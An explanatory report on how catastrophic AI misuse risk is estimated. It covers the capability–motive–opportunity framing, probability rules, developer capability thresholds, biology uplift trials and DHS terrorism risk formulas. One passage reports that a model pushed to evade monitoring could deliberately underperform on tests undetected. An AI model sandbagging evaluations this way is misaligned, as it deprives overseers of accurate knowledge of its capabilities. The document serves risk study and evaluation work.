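# Modelling catastrophic AI misuse risk when capability, motive and opportunity interact

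## Capability, motive and opportunity, and how they combine

Catastrophic AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale, for example by making a biological weapon or attacking the computers that run a power grid. AI developers, governments and insurers all want to know how likely it is. Researchers don't have a series of past cases to count, so they have to estimate the probability from its components. Many of them take these components from detective work, where a crime requires someone with the means, a motive and an opportunity.

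Capability is the skill, knowledge and resources an actor has for causing the harm, including whatever an AI model adds. Motive is whether the actor wants to cause the harm and will put in the effort. Risk models that count attacks over time express motive as attempts per person per year. Opportunity is the outside conditions that let a willing and able actor go ahead: access to an AI model and materials, and the absence of anyone who notices in time.

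Authors define capability, motive and opportunity slightly differently. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) treats harm as possible only when means (capability), motive and opportunity are all present, and lists the evidence an AI company could collect on each. For a malicious employee, the evidence on motive includes security vetting and records of past violations, and the evidence on opportunity includes access controls and monitoring. The paper puts a model's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals) under means. Under the definitions above, it belongs under opportunity because it is a barrier outside the attacker. Either choice works if the modeller applies it consistently, but counting the barrier under both headings lowers the risk estimate twice for one safeguard.

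### What counts as deliberate catastrophic misuse

Misuse requires a person who intends harm, which excludes accidents of any size and cases where an AI system pursues a harmful course that no person asked for. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies catastrophes by intent, competence and responsible entity, among other things. It labels the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as intentional, competent and human, because a malicious person uses a capable model to carry out an attack more effectively.

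*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) scores the risk from misuse separately from the risk of an AI system acting on its own. The score for a system acting on its own depends on seven variables, including autonomy and strategic competence. The misuse score depends on only four, because a system can make its user far more dangerous without acting much on its own.

Misuse and harm by autonomous systems can overlap. If a person directs an autonomous agent at a target and leaves it to act alone, the harm is misuse because a person intended it, but an autonomous system also carried it out. Adding the two risks together may therefore count the case twice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* leaves its rule for combining the scores as a placeholder and notes that a real rule would need to account explicitly for overlap and dependence.

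A model must also specify how large a harm counts as catastrophic. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion. For scale, he cites damage estimates of $10 billion for the 2017 NotPetya malware attack and trillions for Covid-19. Using a different threshold, or counting deaths instead of dollars, will give a different probability for what sounds like the same event.

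### One cause or several

A single-cause model uses one factor, usually capability, to represent the whole risk. Capability is an attractive choice because a laboratory can test what an AI model is able to do, while nobody can run a comparable test on the intentions of potential attackers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that most public attempts at risk estimation stop at measuring capabilities. They object that a capability score is only an input to a risk model, because it leaves out how attackers behave, which targets they choose and how the harm comes about.

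The same habit shapes how people describe attackers. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found that some labelled attackers "low-skilled", "expert" or "well-resourced", while several didn't describe them at all. Zhang proposes six attributes instead: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. These are a clear improvement for designing tests, but all six are forms of capability as defined above, except possibly time horizon, which partly reflects patience and therefore has a small element of motive.

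A single-cause model can still correctly predict the relative change in risk, even though the level of risk remains unknown. If motive and opportunity stay the same, and the newly capable people resemble those who were already capable, doubling the number of capable people doubles the risk, whatever it was to begin with.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean the increase in an actor's chance of success that AI provides over the tools already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, speaks of assistance "beyond what would otherwise be possible", and CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares a model with the tools an actor already has. Uplift expressed as a ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline risk, which is the estimated risk without the AI capability. Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology*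 that by mid-2025 the company's measurements indicated models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. A tripling would be alarming if the baseline chance of success were one in ten, but might not be if it were one in a million.

A multicausal model uses several factors and a rule for combining them. Most of the difficulty is in the rule.

### The chain rule

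Write C for the event that a person is capable, M for the event that the person is motivated, and O for the event that the person has the opportunity. Then

P(C and M and O) = P(C) × P(M given C) × P(O given C and M)

This is the chain rule of probability, which always holds. The second term is the share of capable people who are motivated, rather than of people in general. The third is the share of capable, motivated people who have an opportunity. The factors can be taken in any order. A modeller can start from motive and ask what share of motivated people are capable, which is often the more natural question about AI because uplift then acts mainly on one term.

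Many estimates drop the conditions and use P(C) × P(M) × P(O). This shortcut is valid only if the three factors are independent. The wish to kill would have to be equally common among trained virologists and accountants, and a specialist with a grudge would have to be no better placed to get hold of materials than a passer-by. As an illustration, if one person in five could obtain what an attack takes, but four in five working specialists could, the shortcut would understate P(O) by a factor of four for an attacker who is a specialist. If the police watch motivated people closely, the shortcut instead overstates those people's opportunity.

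*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of the steps in an attack, arguing that every step is necessary and that this implies a particular form of independence. The product is exact if the people supplying the numbers estimated each step assuming the earlier ones were already complete, because those estimates are the conditional terms of the chain rule (the terms that a Bayesian network stores in tables). If they estimated each step by itself, the product is an approximation that ignores dependence between steps and could be too high or too low. A reader cannot tell from the numbers alone which kind of estimate they gave. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook dependencies of this kind.

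### Ten people in a million

The missing condition can make a large difference. Suppose that in a population of 1,000,000 people, 10,000 are capable of some terrible act and 10 are motivated to commit it. The number who are both could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

Under independence, the expected number of capable people among the ten is 1% of 10, or 0.1. This is an average over many such populations, and the chance that at least one of the ten is capable is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%. Without independence, the number could range from 0, if none of the ten are experts, to 10, if all of them are.

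The separate totals allow an overlap of anywhere from 0 to 10. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. The upper limit is the size of the smaller group, here 10. The lower limit is the sum of the two group sizes minus the whole population, or zero if that is negative, as it is here (10,000 + 10 − 1,000,000). With opportunity as a third group, the upper limit is the size of the smallest of the three, and the lower limit in a case like this is still zero.

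Both totals in the example are exact, so better surveys of capable people or of motivated people would not narrow the range. Only information about the overlap between the two groups would narrow it, and the overlap is the hardest of these quantities to observe.

### The two populations

The best-known argument about AI and weapons of mass destruction concerns the overlap between capability and motive. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Karnofsky wrote that few people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that the overlap with those who would want to is "even smaller". He argues that if an AI model could act as an expert adviser to anyone with access to it, the scarcity of expertise would no longer protect the rest of us. He gives a number only for the group with the expertise, citing an estimate from congressional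 testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble a known influenza virus, and notes that others might put it lower.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) make a stronger version of the argument in *Dark Speculation*. They see "little to no overlap" between the people who know how to make a bioweapon and the people who wish to use one, and argue that AI can close the gap by letting the second group acquire the skills of the first. Amodei goes further and suggests that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated", because somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a great deal to lose. He grants that there are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a mathematician, and Bruce Ivins, who seems to have been behind the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefence researcher.

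These claims differ in strength. If motive is rare, the overlap is almost always smaller than the group of experts, even when all ten motivated people are experts. "Little to no overlap" is consistent with independence, which would give an overlap of only 0.1 people. Only Amodei claims that the overlap is smaller than it would be if capability and motive were independent.

The table continues the example to show how much the difference matters once AI spreads the capability. It gives the expected number of people who are both capable and motivated, on the assumption that AI makes more people capable regardless of their motives.

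| Overlap before AI | 10,000 capable | 100,000 capable | All 1,000,000 capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Independent | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Full | 10 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, everyone who wants to cause a catastrophe is able to, so the lower Fréchet bound equals the upper one and the overlap no longer matters. AI has added 10 people in the top row, 9.9 in the middle row and none in the bottom row. The argument therefore barely depends on the negative correlation, but it does require that most of the people who want to cause a catastrophe lack the ability today. If they already have it and something else holds them back, an expert adviser changes little.

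The table probably understates the effect of partial spread, because an adviser that answers whoever asks does not spread capability at random. Suppose none of the 10,000 capable people were motivated, and only the ten motivated people ask the adviser. The capable population grows by 0.1%, to 10,010, while the number of people who are both capable and motivated rises from 0 to 10. In terms of the chain rule, P(C) barely changes, but P(M given C) rises from zero to about one in a thousand. The rate of motive among trained virologists is therefore no guide to the rate among people whom a chatbot has trained.

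The objection Amodei rates highest concerns the figure of ten. Most lone attackers are disturbed and erratic, and a project that takes months may demand more patience than they have. A biological attack also offers little that they seem to want, since it may infect the attacker and is hard to aim. If only one in ten would finish the project, the ten in the table become one. Amodei answers that ideological terrorists do prepare for long periods, as the hijackers of 11 September 2001 did, and that a motive this extreme has to occur only once. He also says he would bet against attacks coming as soon as they become widely possible. His answer is enough to show that the probability of such a motive is above zero, but it does not supply the rate that the calculation needs.

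The number of motivated people can also change. Motive includes willingness to make the effort, so if AI shortens the work from years to weeks, some people who would never have started may start. This positive dependence between capability and motive can exist alongside the negative one Amodei describes. Years of training filter out most people who would do harm, but any given person is more likely to attempt harm if they have the ability.

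The argument can also fail if attackers lack opportunity. Karnofsky notes that tight enough restrictions on precursor materials and DNA synthesis could make such weapons infeasible to produce even with expert advice. A researcher in a biodefence laboratory already has lawful access to equipment that a novice with an AI adviser would have to obtain, so the old P(O given C and M), drawn from cases like Ivins, may be too high for such novices. The probability for novices need not stay low, though, since an attacker who finds one route blocked may look for another.

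### Dependence and interaction

People often say "the factors interact" to mean either dependence or an interaction effect, and either can occur without the other. Dependence means the probability of one factor changes with the state of another, as in the overlap example. An interaction effect is the difference between the change in risk when factors change together and the sum of the changes in risk when each changes alone.

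A simple model has two factors, the number of attempts per year and the chance that an attempt succeeds. The expected number of catastrophes per year is their product. In this example, AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 5%, and political turmoil separately raises attempts from one a year to three.

| | Attempts per year | Chance of success | Catastrophes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 1 | 1% | 0.01 |
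| AI only | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Turmoil only | 3 | 1% | 0.03 |
| Both | 3 | 5% | 0.15 |

AI alone adds 0.04 and turmoil alone adds 0.02, which makes 0.06. Together they add 0.14. The gap of 0.08 is the interaction contrast:

R(both) − R(first only) − R(second only) + R(neither)

or 0.15 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.01. The factors in the table are independent, in that attempts are the same with AI as without it. The contrast is positive anyway, because AI now improves the odds of three attempts where before it improved the odds of one. Whenever risk is a product of two factors, the contrast equals the change in one multiplied by the change in the other, here 0.04 × 2, so it is positive whenever both go up.

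A modeller who works with ratios sees no interaction in the same table. AI multiplies the risk by 5, turmoil multiplies it by 3, and both together multiply it by 15, which is the product of the separate effects. A claim that there is an interaction is therefore incomplete unless its author specifies whether the effects were expected to add or to multiply. The additive version is usually the relevant one for decisions, because expected harm depends on the absolute probability of a catastrophe.

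Dependence enters the example if the better odds tempt one additional attacker a year, with or without the turmoil. AI alone then gives two attempts at 5%, or 0.10, and the two changes together give four attempts at 5%, or 0.20. The contrast is still 0.20 − 0.10 − 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.08, but the effect of AI by itself rises from 0.04 to 0.09. A study that tested only for interaction would therefore miss the dependence.

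Contrasts can also be negative, when one factor can substitute for another. An attacker who already has a human expert gains little from an AI that gives the same advice, so the AI helps most when attackers have the least expertise to draw on. If either adviser alone raises the risk from 0.01 to 0.05 and having both leaves it at 0.05, the contrast is −0.04.

### Shares that add up to more than 100%

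When several factors contribute to a risk, people will ask how much of it is due to AI. Epidemiologists faced the same question about diseases with several causes, and Kenneth Rothman gave the standard answer in his article *Causes* (1976). He defined a sufficient cause as a set of conditions that together make the outcome inevitable, and drew it as a pie with each condition as a slice. If any slice is missing, the pie is incomplete and does not cause the disease. A disease can have several pies, some of which share slices.

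Applied to misuse, capability, motive and opportunity are slices of one pie, so the attack does not happen if any of them is missing. All of the harm is therefore attributable to each factor, and the three shares total 300%. The shares need not add up to 100%, because each one measures how much harm would be avoided if that factor alone were removed.

The same holds when the factors only shift the odds. In the independent version of the example above, the risk is 0.15 a year with both changes in place. It would fall by 80%, to 0.03, without the AI, and by 67%, to 0.05, without the turmoil. An official who blames AI for 80% of the risk and a developer who blames the political climate for 67% of it can therefore both be right. Undoing both changes would reduce the risk by 93%, not by 147%, the sum of the two figures.

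In Rothman's picture, baseline risk is the risk from pies that have no AI slice. For example, the cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, without help from a language model. AI leaves these pies in place and adds new ones, in which a model supplies the slice that a trained chemist used to supply.

### When the inputs are guesses

Every input so far has been an exact number, but real inputs are mostly guesses with wide ranges around them. Modellers usually handle these with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each uncertain input from its distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. The modeller then reads off a credible interval, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability, often 90%.

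Dependence between the errors in the guesses also matters, because it can widen the uncertainty in the product without changing the central estimate. Suppose a researcher multiplies three factors and is 90% sure of each to within a factor of ten, with the uncertainty forming a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the errors are unrelated, some will cancel, and the 90% interval for the product will extend a factor of about 54 either side of the central estimate. If the researcher is consistently too pessimistic or too optimistic about all three factors, the errors compound and the interval extends a factor of 1,000 either side.

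## Judging misuse risk from capability alone

AI developers mostly avoid these guesses by estimating capability and leaving out motive and opportunity. They apply this single-cause model through capability thresholds. Each threshold is a written description of something dangerous that an AI model might be able to do, with a commitment to stronger safeguards for any AI model that can do it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria, and The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* lists "measurable" among them. That requirement favours capability over motive.

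According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology and chemistry if it gives "novices" (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools of 2021 did. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

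### From a test score to a category

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how a model gets its category. OpenAI does not ask novices to build weapons. It assumes that a main obstacle for them is laboratory skill, especially tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by practice and rarely write down. It therefore gives the model questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, and compares the score with an "indicative threshold" based on how human experts did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these results:

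| Question set | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because Astra may know the answers to some of the questions it refuses. Astra passes three of the four thresholds with that adjustment and two without it. OpenAI suspects that two of those three have become too easy to be informative. It still treats Astra as High "precautionarily", and says that laboratory studies with people might change the conclusion. It does not treat Astra as Critical in biology, because Astra passed none of the four newer tests of biological design. OpenAI does not convert a score of 63% into a novice's chance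 of success.

The cyber tests more closely resemble real attacks. Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark, possibly helped by old flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a second set from flaws disclosed more recently. Astra then broke into a protected browser and an operating system in a laboratory while OpenAI's experts watched without guiding it. Irregular, an outside testing firm, reported that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for its predecessor, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Whether Astra is Critical therefore depends partly on what "hardened" means. On 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met that level (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

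Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's policy, describes CB-1 as significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain known weapons and deploy them. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and depends on whether a model could replace the extremely specialised experts that a well-resourced team would otherwise need. Anthropic treats Claude Opus 5 as a CB-1 model but not a CB-2 one. It also treats the later Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1, with the same protections.

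MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the CB-2 decision on Claude Mythos 5.1, stresses that the decision depends on labour-intensive evaluations. The latest new automated CB-2 test its reviewers know of dates from May 2026. The definition of CB-2 has also changed. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an earlier version referred to assisting moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the current one requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but with no change in the risk, a model that greatly helps an expert team without replacing its best people could meet the old definition and miss the new one.

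Anthropic has moved partly away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2*, a summary of its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, which involves judgement calls.

### What the categories assume about attackers

Each category depends on beliefs about motive and opportunity that its definition leaves without a number.

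| Category | Attacker in view | Assumption about motive | Assumption about opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | A novice with basic technical training | Some novices want mass harm and would finish the work | They can get materials and nobody stops them |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Anyone who can direct the model | Some users want severe damage, and giving a goal is effort enough | They reach the model, and defenders have not already fixed the flaws |
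| Anthropic CB-1 | A person or group with basic technical training | Some would deploy a weapon as well as make one | Access to materials, with the model's help in obtaining them counted as capability |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without top specialists | Some organisation wants a novel weapon | It has premises and can work unnoticed |

OpenAI's High threshold for biological capability also uses a fixed baseline of 2021, so it measures how far AI in general has raised a novice's capability since then. Releasing one more model in 2026 could add much less risk than that overall rise suggests, because similar models are already on sale.

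OpenAI considers opportunity only after it has decided Astra's category. It concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and at first limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. The safeguards and the access limit both reduce opportunity. The company reports how often Astra refuses harmful requests in tests, but does not turn that rate into a probability of catastrophe.

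Judging misuse risk from capability alone can be defended if a threshold is treated as a trigger for precautions. The developer then assumes that a willing attacker exists and asks only whether the model would help. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an "(imperfect) proxy for risk", but they grant that risk estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a definite cutoff. A company that has to decide quickly whether to release a model can use a cutoff. The drawback is that the company may restrict a model that few people would have misused, and OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interfere with legitimate security work.

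Some of the same researchers are more critical in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). They object that many thresholds rest on benchmarks or narrow scenarios and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. This matters most when someone reads "High" as the likelihood of a catastrophe, which the label doesn't measure.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

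Even the capability part of the inference has a gap, because a person has to act on what the model tells them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, access to an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to work with the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before being assigned to a group.

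The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers had registered completion of the three core tasks in advance as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four.

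Although participants with AI did not finish more often, they tended to get further. They did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

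After the trial, because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a "typical" task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 novices would complete such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would with AI, with an interval from about 7 to 26. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%.

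This result is uncertain, and "no significant difference" summarizes it poorly. Amodei gave figures of a doubling and a tripling for models of about the same period. The interval includes a small loss and the doubling, but not the tripling. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and forecasters had also expected a larger effect. At the success rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks.

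Still, the top of the interval is only about 3.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty about how many people want to cause a catastrophe, or how many of them are already capable, can easily be larger. A bigger trial would reduce uncertainty about the factor that researchers already know best.

The trial also held motive and opportunity fixed. Participants received a laboratory and materials, so the trial did not test whether a novice could get them. They earned an hourly wage, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. An attacker would have the added difficulty of finding a laboratory, but might also work through the night for a year. The tasks were also separate and partly simplified, so the completion rates do not estimate how often a novice could carry out the project alone.

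Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case, since models and users both improve. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* presents the trial's result as a snapshot of mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, still relies on this trial for novices' laboratory work and includes no later equivalent.

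### On screen and at the bench

Novices gain far more from AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding problems from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Novices showed no benefit from AI on one set of long written questions.

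The gap may exist partly because novices can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Chan and colleagues rightly caution against comparing uplift figures from such different settings, but the contrast is still a reason not to treat a score on a question set as a novice's chance of success.

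The laboratory result suggests that tacit knowledge still protects us, which many people find reassuring. In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) had already argued that safety assessments which rely on this protection "may create a false sense of security". They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself the complex chemistry he needed to build a bomb. They also questioned three models from 2024 about producing a known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated user to a biological weapon.

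The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can acquire practical skill without a teacher, a possibility that no trial of paid students can rule out. But the case was chosen because the person succeeded, so it doesn't show how many equally determined people failed. Accurate guidance in a dialogue with specialists is also weaker evidence than a novice's finished work. The trial and the RAND paper are compatible if AI helps a persistent person more than an average undergraduate. Nobody has measured whether it does. If it does, capability depends partly on motive, and a threshold for "novices" doesn't account for that.

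### Ruling risk out and ruling it in

The best argument for using capability alone comes from the way the factors multiply. Let *a* be the number of attempts per year, *s* the chance that an attempt succeeds if nothing outside the attacker stops it, and *o* the chance that nothing does. The expected number of catastrophes per year is a × s × o. If AI changes only capability, from s₀ to s₁, the added risk is

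a × o × (s₁ − s₀)

When s₁ equals s₀, the added risk is zero for every value of *a* and *o*. A developer who could show that a model gives attackers nothing new would not need to know their intentions. If nobody had a motive, there would be no attempts and the risk would also be zero, but capability is the factor a laboratory has some hope of ruling out.

Capability tests support conclusions of high risk much less strongly than conclusions of low risk, because they don't measure how often people attempt an attack. Suppose a test shows that AI raises the chance of success from 1% to 10%. If one unhindered attempt occurs per century, the added risk is 0.0009 expected catastrophes per year. If one occurs every year, it is 0.09, a hundred times as much.

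Ruling risk out requires convincing evidence that the gain is near zero, and a null result from a small trial doesn't provide it. If the upper end of the interval from Hong and colleagues applied to a whole attack, AI could add as much as 1.62 times the baseline risk. Even inferring low risk from a null result therefore requires some idea of the baseline, unless the tests can bring the upper limit close to 1.

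A low test score is no more reliable. OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on capability, because better prompting, further training or better tools might reveal more. When it pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it also found that the model could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught. Developers who want to rule out a capability have to show that they tried hard enough to find it.

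Uplift studies also have to test the right people. Chan and colleagues expect a lone attacker to gain mainly information, while an organised group can combine that information with skills and equipment it already has. *LLMs Didn’t Help Novices Build Viruses* goes further and argues that novices are probably the wrong focus for the most extreme risks. A study that finds no uplift for novices doesn't show how much the same model would help a trained team.

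### When AI adds no capability and still adds risk

The formula above assumed that AI leaves attempts and opportunity alone. If it changes them while *s* stays the same, the added risk is

s × (a₁ × o₁ − a₀ × o₀)

and a capability test will miss all of it. Take a skilled group with a 20% chance of success that makes one attempt every ten years, with nothing to stop it. The expected rate is 0.02 catastrophes per year. If AI takes over the tedious work and the group now tries every two years, the rate rises to 0.10, although no single attempt is any likelier to succeed. For novices with a 0.01% chance, the same increase in attempts adds only 0.00004 per year. The inference from "no new capability" to "no new risk" is therefore safest for people who could do almost nothing before, and least safe for people who were dangerous already.

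Jackson and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, a cyber espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Anthropic's investigation. The group presumably already had competent hackers, and AI plausibly let each of them attack more targets in a month. Comparing the group's best work with and without AI would not show that change. Critical cyber capability does capture some of it, because an attacker who supplies only a general goal puts very little effort into each attack.

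AI can also increase an attacker's opportunity. Companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences, and OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests whether models can help get around this screening. A version of Astra without its usual refusals scored 0.728 on that test, against 0.726 for its predecessor, and SecureBio's experts were unsure whether its best answer would work in practice. The test treats evading screening as a capability of the model, but for the attacker, a successful evasion removes an outside obstacle without improving laboratory skill. A developer who tested only for laboratory skill would record no uplift and miss the increased risk from people who already had the skill but lacked the material.

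## The terrorism formula of threat, vulnerability and consequence

Governments were combining several factors into one estimate of deliberate harm long before they worried about AI. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set up after the attacks of September 2001, has to divide a limited budget among ports, power grids and many other possible targets. To compare them, it has used the formula

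Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability that someone attacks the target. Vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs. Consequence is the loss from a successful attack, in lives or money. If an attack has a 10% chance of occurring, a 50% chance of succeeding if it occurs, and would kill 1,000 people if it succeeded, the risk is 50 expected deaths.

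Capability affects both threat and vulnerability, so these terms don't match capability, motive and opportunity one to one. In testimony to Congress, RAND (2008) tied terrorism risk to a person or group having both the capability and the intent to attack, so threat contains capability as well as motive. Vulnerability is mostly opportunity, because it depends on guards and detection, but it also depends on capability, because skilled attackers succeed more often against the same guards. An AI model that makes attackers more skilled can therefore raise both threat and vulnerability. In the notation of the previous section, threat is roughly *a* and vulnerability is *s* × *o*. Consequence has no counterpart, because the earlier examples only counted attacks above some threshold of harm.

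The formula works well for natural hazards. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) traces it to nineteenth-century forecasts of flooding on the Thames. For a river, threat is the yearly chance of a given flow, vulnerability is the chance that a levee fails under it, and consequence is the damage on the flood plain. Engineers have decades of records and a good understanding of the physics, although an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10 is still common. The terms are not entirely separate, since better levees encourage people to build behind them. But the chance of a high flow doesn't depend on how weak a levee is, whereas terrorists can choose a target because it is weak.

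### A tree with 17 stages

For bioterrorism, DHS divided the formula into many steps. Its 2006 assessment covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, a diagram that starts from one event and branches at each later event into the possible outcomes. The method came from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to study accidents at nuclear reactors. The National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk* (2008) describes 17 stages, from how often a group attempts an attack, through its choices of target and agent, to whether anyone detects the attack. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along the path. Multiplying that probability by the scenario's expected deaths gives its contribution to the risk.

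The probabilities came from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting estimates from specialists, and could depend on what had happened at earlier stages. In theory, the tree for one agent could have 350 million paths. But many paths ended early, for instance because the group failed to make the agent, and the largest tree had 192,928 scenarios. The experts gave a range for each probability, so DHS used Monte Carlo simulation to draw 500 versions of each agent's tree.

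DHS then divided all the results by a constant so that the average risks of the 28 agents added up to 1. It did not publish the constant, so readers could learn that one agent carried twice the risk of another, but not whether either estimate was ten deaths or ten million.

In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment and advised against basing any decision on it until DHS had corrected it. The committee reported mathematical errors, including one in the expected number of attacks, and a model of disease spread that was too detailed for the available data. It also objected to how the tree handled repeated attacks, because every assumption in the model would change after the first attack.

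The review's most important criticism concerned the terrorists' decisions. The tree represented the choice of a target or agent as a random draw, with probabilities that did not depend on how much harm the attack would do, even though terrorists choose partly on that basis. The committee argued that in problems this complex, the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". DHS (2008) answered a draft of the review at length and attached a poll of risk and decision analysts and a paper on the "alleged" mathematical errors.

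### How correlation can reverse a ranking

Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula ignores correlations among its terms, that the risks it produces don't add up properly, that an agency can't use its scores to decide how best to divide a budget, and that its three inputs are subjective and ambiguous.

Correlation between threat and vulnerability can cause targets to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose targets A and B have the same consequence. At A, the guards are away half the time. Attackers know when, and are then certain to attack and succeed. When the guards are present, nobody attacks and no attack would work. Threat and vulnerability at A are therefore either both 1 or both 0, with equal probability. At B, both are always 0.6.

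| | Average threat | Average vulnerability | Product of the averages | True average of the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Target B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

An analyst who multiplies the averages will protect B first, although A suffers more successful attacks. The missing quantity is the covariance, which measures how far two numbers rise and fall together:

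average of (T × V) = average T × average V + covariance of T and V

At A, the covariance is 0.25. If the attackers were badly informed and came only when the guards were present, the covariance would be −0.25 and the true risk would be zero. So two averages of 0.5 are compatible with any risk from 0 to 0.5 (the Fréchet bounds again).

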